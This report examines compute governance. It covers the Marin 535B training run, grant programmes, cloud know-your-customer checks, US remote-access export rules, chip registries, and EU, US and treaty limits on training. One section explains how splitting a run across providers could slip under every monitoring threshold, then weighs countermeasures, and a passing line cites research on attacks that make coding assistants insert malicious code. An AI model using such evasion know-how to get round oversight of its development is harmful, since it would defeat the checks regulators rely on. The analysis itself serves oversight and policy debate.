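The foundation's support fixed the number of chips, and Marin wanted the best model it could have by December. Dial, who led the design, explains in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (2026) how these limits shaped the model. The plan allowed about 25 days for preparation, 80 for training and 15 in reserve.

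Every week, the team asked whether to start training or spend another week making the software faster. With 80 days left, a week's delay would leave 73, so it would be worthwhile only if the model then trained at least 10% faster. The team rejected designs that looked efficient in theory but ran slowly on these chips, because only the speed it could reach in practice would count by December.

Memory was the other constraint, because training needs about 16 bytes per parameter, or 8.6 terabytes for the whole model, and each chip has about 0.2 terabytes. The team therefore had to divide the model among many chips. Chips can exchange 900 gigabytes a second within a rack but only 50 gigabytes a second between racks, so it was important to keep most of the traffic inside a rack.

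Each layer of Marin's mixture-of-experts model has 384 small networks, or experts, and uses eight of them for each token. The team first planned to have each chip store a slice of every layer and fetch the other slices when needed, but the largest model that fitted in a rack this way had 360 billion parameters. *Expert parallelism at hero scale* (Wojdyla, 2026) describes the alternative the team chose, in which each chip permanently keeps its own experts and receives the tokens that need them. Moving tokens takes less memory than moving all the experts' weights, which made room for a model about 50% larger with the same number of active parameters.

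This method has a cost. Each expert has a fixed number of places for tokens, and when too many tokens choose the same expert, some miss out. In the version that Wojdyla describes, this happened to 3.4% of the assignments. The chips ran at 21.5% of their peak speed. At that rate, the run would take about 70 days:

2.5 × 10²⁴ ÷ (768 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.215 × 86,400) ≈ 70

Here 2.5 × 10¹⁵ is the peak speed of one GB200 in operations a second, and 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. At 40% of peak speed, the figure used for the programmes in the table, the same run would take 37 days. Recipients with less experience than Marin may well achieve less than 21.5%, so a cautious applicant would halve the amounts in the table.

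The deadline also made the team more careful. Two earlier mixture-of-experts models had trained without any jumps in error, and a very different design would have lost the benefit of that experience. The team gave up some possible gains in quality in Dial's design to reduce the chance that the run would fail or finish late.

In the weeks before the launch, the team used the new chips heavily and looked for anything odd. On about one run in ten, a faulty calculation made part of the model collapse roughly once every 10,000 steps. The main run would have about 390,000 steps of 46 million tokens each, so a fault like that could have ruined it. Another problem appeared only when the team raised one learning rate by 20%. A grant that covered just the final run would have left no time to find these problems.

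### Ahead of schedule

The main run began in August 2026. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) gave 1 December as the end date for pre-training, which finished on 5 November, 26 days early. Hardware failed along the way, but the software restarted the run automatically. Hall wrote in September that the team had not needed a system for calling engineers at night.

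Before the run, Marin published a forecast of the model's score on Paloma, a test of how well a model predicts many kinds of text. It based the forecast on runs 300 times smaller. Marin does not appear to have published the final score, or results on coding and reasoning tests, by early December. The two earlier mixture-of-experts models finished with errors within 1% of those forecast, so a large surprise on text prediction is unlikely. Those results are weaker evidence of how useful the model will be after post-training, the stage where Marin had the least experience.

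Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that a strict definition of open-source AI requires. Marin publishes its recipe and its checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Researchers can use these to check when an ability appeared and which data the model had seen by then, even if the finished model is mediocre.

### Whether grants change what people train

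Marin's history is good evidence that a grant affects a model's design as well as its size. The 32-billion-parameter run changed chips halfway through because of which chips Google had available. Feuer writes that Snowball involved compromises to suit the TPUs Marin had. A new design for an earlier model should have made training 6.7 times more efficient, but the team achieved only 3.6 times on the older TPU v4. The 535-billion-parameter model is that size because Marin had 768 chips and a December deadline.

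It is less clear whether grants lead people to train things they would otherwise have given up on. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* reports that many of the 600 teams did research that would have been difficult or impossible without the programme. The projects it highlights are varied:

- The AI Institute for Resilient Agriculture is training a model to identify insects, weeds and plant diseases, using more than 134 million pairs of images and descriptions.
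- Researchers at the University of California San Diego are developing a model that helps plan radiotherapy for cervical cancer.
- A team at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette tested whether attackers could make AI coding assistants insert malicious code.
- Cornell University researchers trained models to untie and tie knots in a simulation, and found that they got worse as the knots became more complex.

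None of these projects aimed to pre-train a large general-purpose language model. This is consistent with the size of the average award, but researchers may also have asked for small amounts because their questions needed no more. The agency that runs the programme supplied these examples and has good reason to choose successful ones.

Small awards can matter a lot in specialised fields. MarinDNA, a sister project of Marin, produced a one-billion-parameter DNA model that competes with the 40-billion-parameter Evo 2. Open Athena says the smaller model took about 1,980 times less compute to train. Evo 2 was trained on 9.3 trillion DNA letters, which works out to 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the 6ND rule, so MarinDNA's model would have needed about 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. That is less than 800 H100-hours, which India's portal would approve automatically and which would cost under $2,000 to rent. The earlier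 experiments must have cost more, but a university department could plausibly pay for those too.

Measuring the effect of compute grants requires knowing what unsuccessful applicants did. Some probably found chips elsewhere, some trained a smaller model and some dropped the project. A programme with more good applications than it has GPU-hours to support could choose among them by lottery and follow both groups for two years. If the winners trained new models and the losers mostly fine-tuned existing ones, the grants would have caused that difference. If both groups published similar work, the programme would mainly be saving universities money, and it might achieve more by giving a few projects enough compute for a run like Marin's.

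## What cloud providers and governments can see of a training run

Applicants for a compute grant usually have to describe what they want to train, but paying customers usually do not. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, pointed out that US cloud companies were not even required to verify who was renting their AI chips. A provider still learns a good deal about a large training run from the order, the bill and the electricity meter. If this information is enough to tell what the customer is doing, a government could use it to oversee AI development without seeing anyone's code or data.

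### What a provider learns without reading the data

A data centre operator knows how many chips each customer uses, what type they are, when they run and how much internet traffic passes through them, according to Heim and colleagues. When they place an order, customers also specify how the chips should be linked, and the operator can measure how much power the machines draw.

| Information | What it reveals | How well it separates training from inference |
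|---|---|---|
| Identity and payment | Who signed the contract and who pays, though a shell company can hide the real owner | Poorly, unless the customer is known for one or the other |
| Type and number of chips | The most arithmetic the customer can do per hour | Poorly, because both can use the same chips |
| Links between chips | Whether thousands of chips can work on one job | Fairly well, because a service can run many separate copies of a model |
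| Duration | The total GPU-hours, and so an upper limit on FLOP | Poorly, though a training run ends and a service may not |
| Internet traffic | How much data enters and leaves, and when | Well in simple cases |
| Power | Whether the chips are busy | Fairly well if the service has public users, who are less active at night |

The amount of computation is easier to establish than its purpose, but it is still uncertain, because the customer's bill doesn't depend on how efficiently the chips are used. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 H100s for 60 days, or 14.4 million GPU-hours. The chips could do 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP at peak speed, 2.1 × 10²⁵ at 40% of peak (about what outsiders estimate for GPT-4), or 1.1 × 10²⁵ at the 21% that EngGPT2 reached.

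Egan and Heim warn that the total computing power a customer uses may be two to four times what went into the finished model, because developers also use rented chips for experiments. A provider can therefore show much more easily that a customer stayed below a threshold than that the customer crossed one.

Network traffic is the best guide to whether a cluster is training a model or serving users. A cluster that serves users needs a constant internet connection, while a training cluster usually reads data stored on site. A developer has to upload the text for a six-trillion-token training run, about 24 terabytes, only once. If 1,000 H100s were serving users, each running a small model at 10,000 tokens a second, they would send out about 3.5 terabytes every day.

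This guide is less reliable when a company generates text for its own use. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers that only the training software reads. Developers also have models write training data, and they run AI agents on their own code. All of this is inference, but little of the text leaves the data center, and the chips may be busy day and night. A provider that judged by traffic and power use would probably mistake it for training. The mistake would be harmless for reinforcement learning, where the answers are part of a training run, but the provider would be wrong about the agents.

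One solution is to have the customer supply the missing evidence. Egan and Heim mention "proof of training" as an idea for further research. It might let a developer show how it used its chips without revealing its data or model.

What a provider can see also depends on the service it sells. Some cloud companies offer "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to look at a customer's data. A serverless training service such as Tinker runs every training step itself, so it can count the tokens and parameters directly and may see much more of a customer's training run than a company that rents out a cluster.

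### Know-your-customer checks

In a know-your-customer check, a business establishes who its customer is before serving them. Banks do this to prevent money laundering. Egan and Heim propose a similar duty for companies that rent out AI chips, with the US Department of Commerce in charge.

The provider would check only customers whose total computation was approaching a threshold. Egan and Heim suggested initially setting the threshold at about the compute used for GPT-4 and reviewing it regularly. The provider would work out each customer's total from its chip-hours and set warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. If it assumed 40% utilisation, the customer with 10,000 H100s would set off these warnings on days 30 and 48. If the customer had not passed the checks by day 60, the provider would cut it off.

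This would rarely surprise a provider. Chips are scarce, so customers who want thousands of them have to ask well in advance, usually through a sales team. Egan and Heim also expect most customers to be either far below the threshold or far above it.

Before a customer crossed the threshold, the provider would have to:

- record the company's legal status, address, tax number, directors and board members, and check them against government registers;
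- identify everyone who controls the company or owns at least 25% of it;
- ask what the compute is for, in broad terms, and look into anyone to whom the customer sublets it;
- watch for changes, such as signs of training by a customer that had said it would only run a finished model.

Most of this information would stay with the provider. The provider would report a customer to a new unit in the Commerce Department only if the customer fitted a "high-risk" profile. A customer might fit the profile because it was on a sanctions list, had strong links to a country of concern, could not explain its funding, or wanted far more compute than the leading models use. The government could then order the provider to pause or stop the service. To get a complete list of large training runs, a government would need to impose a wider reporting duty.

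*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) sets out a broader role for cloud providers as intermediaries between regulators and AI developers. Besides verifying customers, providers would protect the models on their machines from theft, keep records that regulators could use, and enforce the rules by refusing or ending service. The paper treats a customer's identity, the type of work and the amount of compute as separate things to verify.

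Some providers are too close to the customers they would check, which weakens this approach. Google trains its own models, and the cloud providers that serve OpenAI and Anthropic own shares in them that would lose value if the providers cut them off. Egan and Heim suggest that the scheme could extend to companies that train on their own hardware, though this would probably require a new presidential order. They also want the government to bring in outside experts so that it does not depend on the industry's account of what is feasible.

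Know-your-customer checks would be most useful for finding customers that regulators don't know about. Regulators already know that OpenAI trains large models, and can ask it directly.

### Privacy, cost and customers who leave

One objection to these checks is that they could expose personal data or trade secrets. Heim and colleagues reply that a scheme limited to direct buyers of large amounts of compute would place almost no burden on consumers. The checks could also rely on chip-hours, chip types and network layouts, which providers already record.

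That answer works well for personal data but less well for trade secrets. A company's chip-hours and traffic could show when it started its next model and roughly how large the model would be. That information would be valuable to competitors, including some of the providers themselves. Heim and colleagues recommend limits on what regulators may request, along with internal inspectors and public reports. A ban on passing the information to a provider's own AI developers would also help.

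Know-your-customer checks should cost far less for compute than for finance, because only a few compute customers would need a full check. Critics of financial regulation have often called know-your-customer rules costly and burdensome, and US financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022. Forecasters expect 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. Even if each model needed its own check, at an assumed $100,000 each, the total would be $16.5 million.

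Enforcing the checks may be harder than carrying them out. US banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 to 1985, while regulators did not enforce them. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. Compute regulators would oversee companies that have far more technical knowledge than the regulators do, and would need enough expertise to notice when a provider was not carrying out its checks.

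The third objection is that customers could move to countries without such rules. Egan and Heim accept that this could happen if the United States acted alone, and that American cloud companies could lose business. They want the government to agree on common standards with Europe, Japan and others, and if necessary to threaten to withhold chips from those that refuse. This threat is strong while most providers depend on American chips, but it would have little effect on a Chinese cloud company that used Huawei's chips.

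### US rules on remote access

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but a company can rent chips through the cloud instead of buying them. In 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify the identity of people opening accounts, to guard against hackers. In January 2024, the department published a draft rule that would have required US cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks.

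The reporting duty depended partly on Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025. The department does not appear to have finalized the rule.

Members of Congress wanted stricter measures, and a 2023 bill would have barred companies from giving users in China or Macau remote access to restricted chips. Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban, arguing that an exported chip is beyond American control, while a cloud company can see how much computing power a customer is using and cut off access at any time. The House of Representatives later passed another bill, the Remote Access Security Act, by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. It was also meant to stop Chinese companies from getting around the export controls by renting chips.

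Meanwhile, the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), was changing the rules for data centres abroad.

- In October 2024, BIS created a scheme under which US companies could ship chips to approved foreign data centres without a separate licence each time. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that operators might have to give BIS detailed information about their customers.
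- In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule set up a worldwide licensing system. Under the text reproduced by CustomsMobile, companies with the broadest approval had to tell BIS 60 days before moving chips between countries. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.
- In January 2026, BIS began to consider some chip exports to China case by case, after three years of presuming that it would refuse them. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), Chinese buyers must check their own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.
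- In May 2026, BIS stated that Chinese companies need a licence for advanced chips even when the chips go to their offices in other countries. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that this requirement dates from November 2023. BIS issued the guidance amid questions about whether Chinese companies had obtained Nvidia's Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia, as Quartz (2026) reported.

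A Chinese company could still rent chips from a foreign data centre owned by someone else. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, restricts this too. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into an overseas data centre that supplies "significant" compute to certain foreign companies. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule.

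Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains the main definitions:

- The foreign companies are those with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, a group that includes China.
- Compute is "significant" when these companies have access to more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, or TPP.
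- The limit applies to one data centre or to several "linked data centers", which share resources, balance their workloads and copy data as a single whole.

"Knowledge" in US export law includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a seller cannot avoid the rule by choosing not to ask.

A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with. For an H100 working with 16-bit numbers, this gives

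1,000 × 16 = 16,000

The limit is therefore about 750 H100s. At 40% utilisation, these chips would do about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP a day, enough to match EngGPT2's total in just over two days. They would need slightly more than a year to reach 10²⁵ FLOP and about a century to match GPT-6 Astra. So Chinese companies can still rent enough chips to train small models or fine-tune without changing whether the data centre needs a licence, but not enough to train a leading model.

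Fairly small clusters of newer chips can also exceed the limit. Marin's 768 GB200s total about 31 million TPP, more than twice the limit, although their only purpose was to train one open model at a ten-person laboratory.

Chip exporters, data centres and foreign chip manufacturers must investigate their customers, including any indirect owners. Part of Egan and Heim's proposal is similar but has a different purpose. The rule requires companies to look for owners in particular countries, while a general scheme would also cover an unknown American or French company training a very large model. The new licence requirement for data centres does not apply to such a company's training.

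A data centre does not have to prove that a Chinese customer is training a model, because the limit is on the amount of processing power. The customer's purpose matters only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products or posts for users, which BIS exempts because it considers them less of a security threat. A provider that sees only chip-hours and traffic would find it hard to confirm that a customer was running nothing else, so it would probably have to rely on contracts, audits or the customer's word.

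Under the rule, data centres that were already supplying significant compute to the listed companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, or they may face export restrictions. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier arrangements "contestable", so parts of the rule could end up in court. BIS is taking comments until 19 January.

Advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now generally need a licence as well. US-owned companies are exempt if the exporter meets certain reporting requirements. BIS chose these countries because it sees a higher risk of chips being diverted from them. It also formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule, including most of the system that would have made large companies give notice before moving chips.

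### What outsiders can detect

Governments can also look for large data centres without a provider's help. Satellite images show buildings, cooling equipment and electrical substations, and repeated images show how quickly a site is growing. An analyst can use this equipment to estimate the site's power, and from that how many chips it could run. According to Transformer, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz think that facilities on this scale would be very hard to keep secret, and that laying fibre cables between several sites would also require large construction projects.

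If each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, a site that draws 100 megawatts can hold about 70,000 of them. At 40% utilisation, those chips could do 10²⁵ FLOP in four days. The building would look the same if they were used all year to answer users' questions. An image of the site therefore gives a limit on what it could train, and power records over time may add a clue about what it is doing.

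The method also works much better for the largest runs. Matching GPT-6 Astra's compute in 100 days would take about 270,000 H100s and 380 megawatts, which few sites can supply. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP over the same period needs only about 2,900 H100s and 4 megawatts. Egan and Heim cite estimates of between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and only a minority of these have AI chips. Someone would have to visit those without them, or ask their owners, to rule them out.

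### Registering clusters and tracking chips

A register of large computing clusters would give officials a list to start from. Biden's 2023 order required companies to report any cluster in a single data centre that could do 10²⁰ operations a second (about 100,000 H100s) if its machines had fast enough links. This requirement ended when the order was revoked.

A register based only on speed can miss hardware that is slow but has enough memory for a large model. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) therefore recommends thresholds for both speed and memory. Marin's 535-billion-parameter model needs about 8.6 terabytes of memory for training, which 108 H100s could provide, but at 40% utilisation they would take almost two years to train it. A memory threshold low enough to include such a cluster would also include many university machines, so registration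 would have to be simple.

A chip registry goes further and records who owns each chip and where it is. The manufacturer could make the first entry, and each later owner would report a sale or a move. Inspectors could then count the chips at a site and compare the number with the registry. Registration would be easiest for new chips, because millions of advanced chips are already in use and their owners would have to register them retroactively.

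The chip itself could confirm its location. In one proposed check, a trusted server sends a message and the chip returns a reply that only it could have signed. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, or 200,000 kilometres a second. If the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the message left, the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometres away along the cable:

200,000 × 0.010 ÷ 2 = 1,000

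Using several servers in different places can narrow down a chip's location further. The check needs secure hardware in the chip, and network delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is. It would help officials find a chip that a smuggler had moved to another country, but it would not show who was using a chip over the internet, which is a matter for customer checks. A data centre in Malaysia with a Chinese customer would therefore pass the location check.

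### Runs divided between providers or sites

Splitting a training run among several providers or sites weakens all these checks, because each observer sees only part of the run. Rahman concludes that a determined developer could train a model that exceeds the legal thresholds while staying below every monitoring threshold, though the extra cost makes this unattractive today. Developers might accept the cost if regulation started to block their training runs.

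When the US government required banks to report large cash transactions, some customers split theirs into smaller ones to avoid the reports, and lawmakers made this a crime. A law on compute could similarly treat deliberate avoidance as an offence in itself, but someone would still have to detect it.

The most direct remedy is for providers to compare information, but Egan and Heim warn that US antitrust law may restrict this because the providers are competitors. The government could publish guidance or pass a law to allow it. US competition authorities have issued such guidance for information about cyber threats, stating that sharing it is unlikely to break the law. Providers could also use a cryptographic method called private set intersection, which lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists.

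Heim and Pilz told Transformer that a government programme for sharing information between providers could reveal a training run split across several of them, which no single company would recognise. This seems practical while a few large companies supply most rented compute. But Kryś and colleagues warned in 2025 that work on customer checks and workload monitoring was moving too slowly to deal with split runs.

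Rahman's other proposals depend less on what providers can measure. Chip tracking shows where hardware is accumulating. Forensic accountants can also look for hardware by following payments for chips, electricity and rent. A company that has spent $50 million on hardware but registered no cluster would have to explain where it went.

A large training project involves engineers, suppliers and accountants, who can act as whistleblowers and report what equipment records miss. The government could reward them, as it rewards tips about money laundering. Challenge inspections would let officials visit a suspicious site at short notice. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman argues that existing technical countermeasures are insufficient alone, but that chip registries, whistleblowers, inspections and ordinary intelligence work could together make split runs visible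 again.

That is plausible within a country where officials can demand accounts and enter buildings. It is much less certain across borders, where inspections need another government's consent. Nobody has tested the combination on a real run, but a trial would be fairly easy to arrange. A government could ask a willing developer to divide a harmless run, then see whether investigators with normal legal powers could find it.

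Mueller, the strongest sceptic discussed in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing", so a government could control it as a general capability only by controlling all distributed computing. Mueller considers that unrealistic at best. Supporters of oversight can reply that they only want to find the few largest users, which is enough as long as dangerous models need very large runs.

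Volunteer projects may have no cloud provider to report them. A coordinator such as Pluralis could still tell a regulator which internet addresses took part, though an address does not identify a person. Kryś and colleagues warn that a fully decentralised project would have no obvious organisation to hold responsible or order to stop.

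## Proposed limits on large training runs and whether they could hold

Neither the European Union nor the United States forbids anyone to train a model above a certain size. Laws that mention training compute set a threshold, and a developer that crosses it must notify a regulator, test its model or publish a safety plan, but may then carry on. A cap would forbid training runs above the threshold, or allow them only with official permission. Caps are still proposals, but they now have powerful supporters. In November 2026, the leaders of OpenAI called for shared limits on how capable AI may become, and Anthropic announced that it had postponed a training run.

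### The European thresholds

The EU's AI Act regulates large models at two levels. Guidelines that are not legally binding set the lower one. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as "general-purpose" if it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate language or turn text into images or video. Its provider, usually the organisation that develops it and puts it on the EU market, must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of open-source models can skip most of the documentation but must still fulfil the other two duties.

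The Act itself sets the higher level. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train is presumed to be among the most capable and therefore to carry "systemic risk". Lawmakers amended the Act in 2026 but did not change this number. The provider of such a model must also test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Open-source providers are not exempt from these duties.

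Under guidelines from the European Commission (2025), a developer estimates its total compute before the main pre-training run starts. If the estimate is over 10²⁵ FLOP, the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission, giving the figure to two significant digits and explaining how it calculated it. The developer may argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but it must supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Good safeguards do not remove a model from the category.

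Whether a model crosses the threshold can depend on how its training compute is counted. By the 6ND rule, pre-training Thinking Machines' first Inkling model took 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just over the threshold, but using a factor of five instead of six gives 9.2 × 10²⁴, just under it. Later training by the same provider also counts, so reinforcement learning could push a model over the threshold after its release.

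Someone who adapts another company's model normally takes on none of these duties unless the adaptation uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For Inkling, a third is 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would cost about $5.1 million at $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation. Almost no fine-tuning job uses nearly that much, and a company that exceeded the threshold would only have to document its own changes.

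The rule is stricter when the original developer has not disclosed its compute. According to the law firm Freshfields, a company that cannot estimate the figure should use a threshold of a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other general-purpose model. Reaching the second threshold, 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, costs about $46,000. A start-up could plausibly exceed it by doing a lot of post-training on a mid-sized model whose compute is undisclosed.

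The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a provider up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If there are 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, as forecasters expect, a unit of that size would have nearly five models per employee.

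Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model they never release falls outside the Act. The Commission interprets the Act as covering a model that a company uses internally if the model is essential to a service the company sells.

### The American thresholds

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It places the most demanding requirements on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, uses the same compute threshold and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

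The 10²⁶ threshold comes from Biden's 2023 executive order, which has been revoked, and there is still no federal threshold. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes a continuing debate in Washington about whether federal law should override state AI rules. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed.

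### A treaty that would ban large runs

The most detailed proposal for a cap comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that superintelligent AI would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it with today's methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would last until developers know how to build such systems safely, which could take decades.

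The treaty would divide training runs into three bands:

- Anyone could do a run of up to 10²² FLOP without permission. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, that is about $14,000 of compute.
- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval, and officials would monitor them.
- Nobody could do a run above 10²⁴ FLOP, which costs about $1.4 million.

Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model, and a cap set too high could be disastrous. DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴) both exceed the cap. People could keep using today's models, but developers could not train new ones of that size.

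To enforce the cap, governments would locate existing chips, track new ones and inspect how their owners use them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s together outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP at 40% utilisation. They would reach 10²² FLOP in 18 days, so the limit on chips would enforce the ban much more effectively than it would enforce the approval rule.

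The treaty would also restrict research into better training algorithms, because these could make models more capable without more compute. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan gives up useful technology, costs industry money, risks exposing secrets to inspectors and could help authoritarian governments. They also accept that the political will for it does not yet exist.

### Two open models against each limit

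A company trained Covenant-72B over the internet on contributors' machines, using 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. A ten-person laboratory trained Marin's largest model on donated chips, using about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The table compares these amounts with each limit.

| Limit | FLOP | Effect of crossing it | Covenant-72B | Marin 535B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, lower limit | 10²² | Approval and monitoring | 48 times the limit | 250 times the limit |
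| EU, general-purpose model | 10²³ | Copyright policy, data summary, documentation | 4.8 times the limit | 25 times the limit |
| Scher and colleagues, cap | 10²⁴ | Ban | 48% of the limit | 2.5 times the limit |
| EU, systemic risk | 10²⁵ | Notification, testing, security | 5% of the limit | 25% of the limit |
| California and New York | 10²⁶ | Safety plans, incident reports | 0.5% of the limit | 2.5% of the limit |

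The American laws do not apply to either project. Outside estimates put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and xAI's Grok 4 over the limit, and their developers are among the richest in the industry.

The EU's lower level covers both models, but complying should take fairly little work. Marin already publishes its data recipe, so it has done most of the work of writing a summary. It may also be able to argue that the rules do not apply, because a provider is someone who supplies a model "in the course of a commercial activity" and Marin's engineers work for a non-profit. For a joint project such as Covenant-72B, Freshfields says that the provider is typically the coordinator, which would be the company Covenant AI. The dozens of people who contributed machines would probably have no obligations.

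Only the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would have banned Marin's model. It would also have banned Apertus, the Swiss public model, which took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Covenant-72B would have needed approval, as would much smaller runs such as Pluralis-8B, at 3.1 × 10²² FLOP, and INTELLECT-1, at 6 × 10²² FLOP. Most academic fine-tuning would still face no controls.

Covenant-72B's contributors would also have had trouble with the limit on chips, because each needed eight B200s, which equal about 18 H100s.

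### Limiting capability instead of compute

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to compare models by how well they predict text. A model gives each possible next token a probability. Its loss, or log-perplexity, over a text of T tokens is

L = −(1/T) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T)

where p₁ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came first, and so on. Perplexity is e to the power L. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens.

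*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's scores even though they help competitors. The losses below are from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column gives the typical (geometric mean) probability of the right token, assuming the losses use natural logarithms.

| Model or stage | Loss | Typical probability of the right token |
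|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| First groundbreaking results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects the next major capabilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

Pachocki proposes "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the tools that now read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. A week later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman backed the idea. They would loosen the limits as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not specify a first limit, choose anyone to check compliance or propose a penalty.

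A limit on loss avoids two weaknesses of a limit on compute. If a developer learns to train an equally good model with a tenth of the compute, a FLOP cap lets it train a much more capable one, but a loss limit stops it at the same point as before. A loss limit also does not restrict small projects while their models are weak. Covenant-72B performs about as well as a model from 2023, so it is probably far from the range that worries Pachocki.

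Measuring loss fairly is harder than counting FLOP. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,200. The one that splits the passage into 1,300 tokens has a loss of 0.92 per token, and the one that splits it into 1,800 has a loss of 0.67. Dividing the total loss by characters instead of tokens would fix this, provided every laboratory used the same text and none had trained on it.

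Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, raises the more serious objection that loss alone is a poor basis for a limit. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss figures in reply and calls loss an excellent research tool, but argues that it misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He adds that a limit based on loss would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which brings safety problems of its own. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pre-training loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

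Pachocki's phrase "and other measurements" could include a test of the finished model. A limit could combine this test with loss, and a developer would have to stop at whichever threshold it reached first. This would cover a model like o3, but it would bring back the problem that tests go out of date. A regulator would also need access to the model, because a cloud company can estimate FLOP from outside but cannot see the model's loss.

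### Voluntary delays

Anthropic has already put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling this "very substantial", because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of a lead of 6 to 12 months.

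The effect on safety is probably much smaller. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the delay and found that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this is a slight underestimate. The figure is low because Anthropic stopped one training run but continued its research, so engineers can spend the six weeks improving the methods they will use in January.

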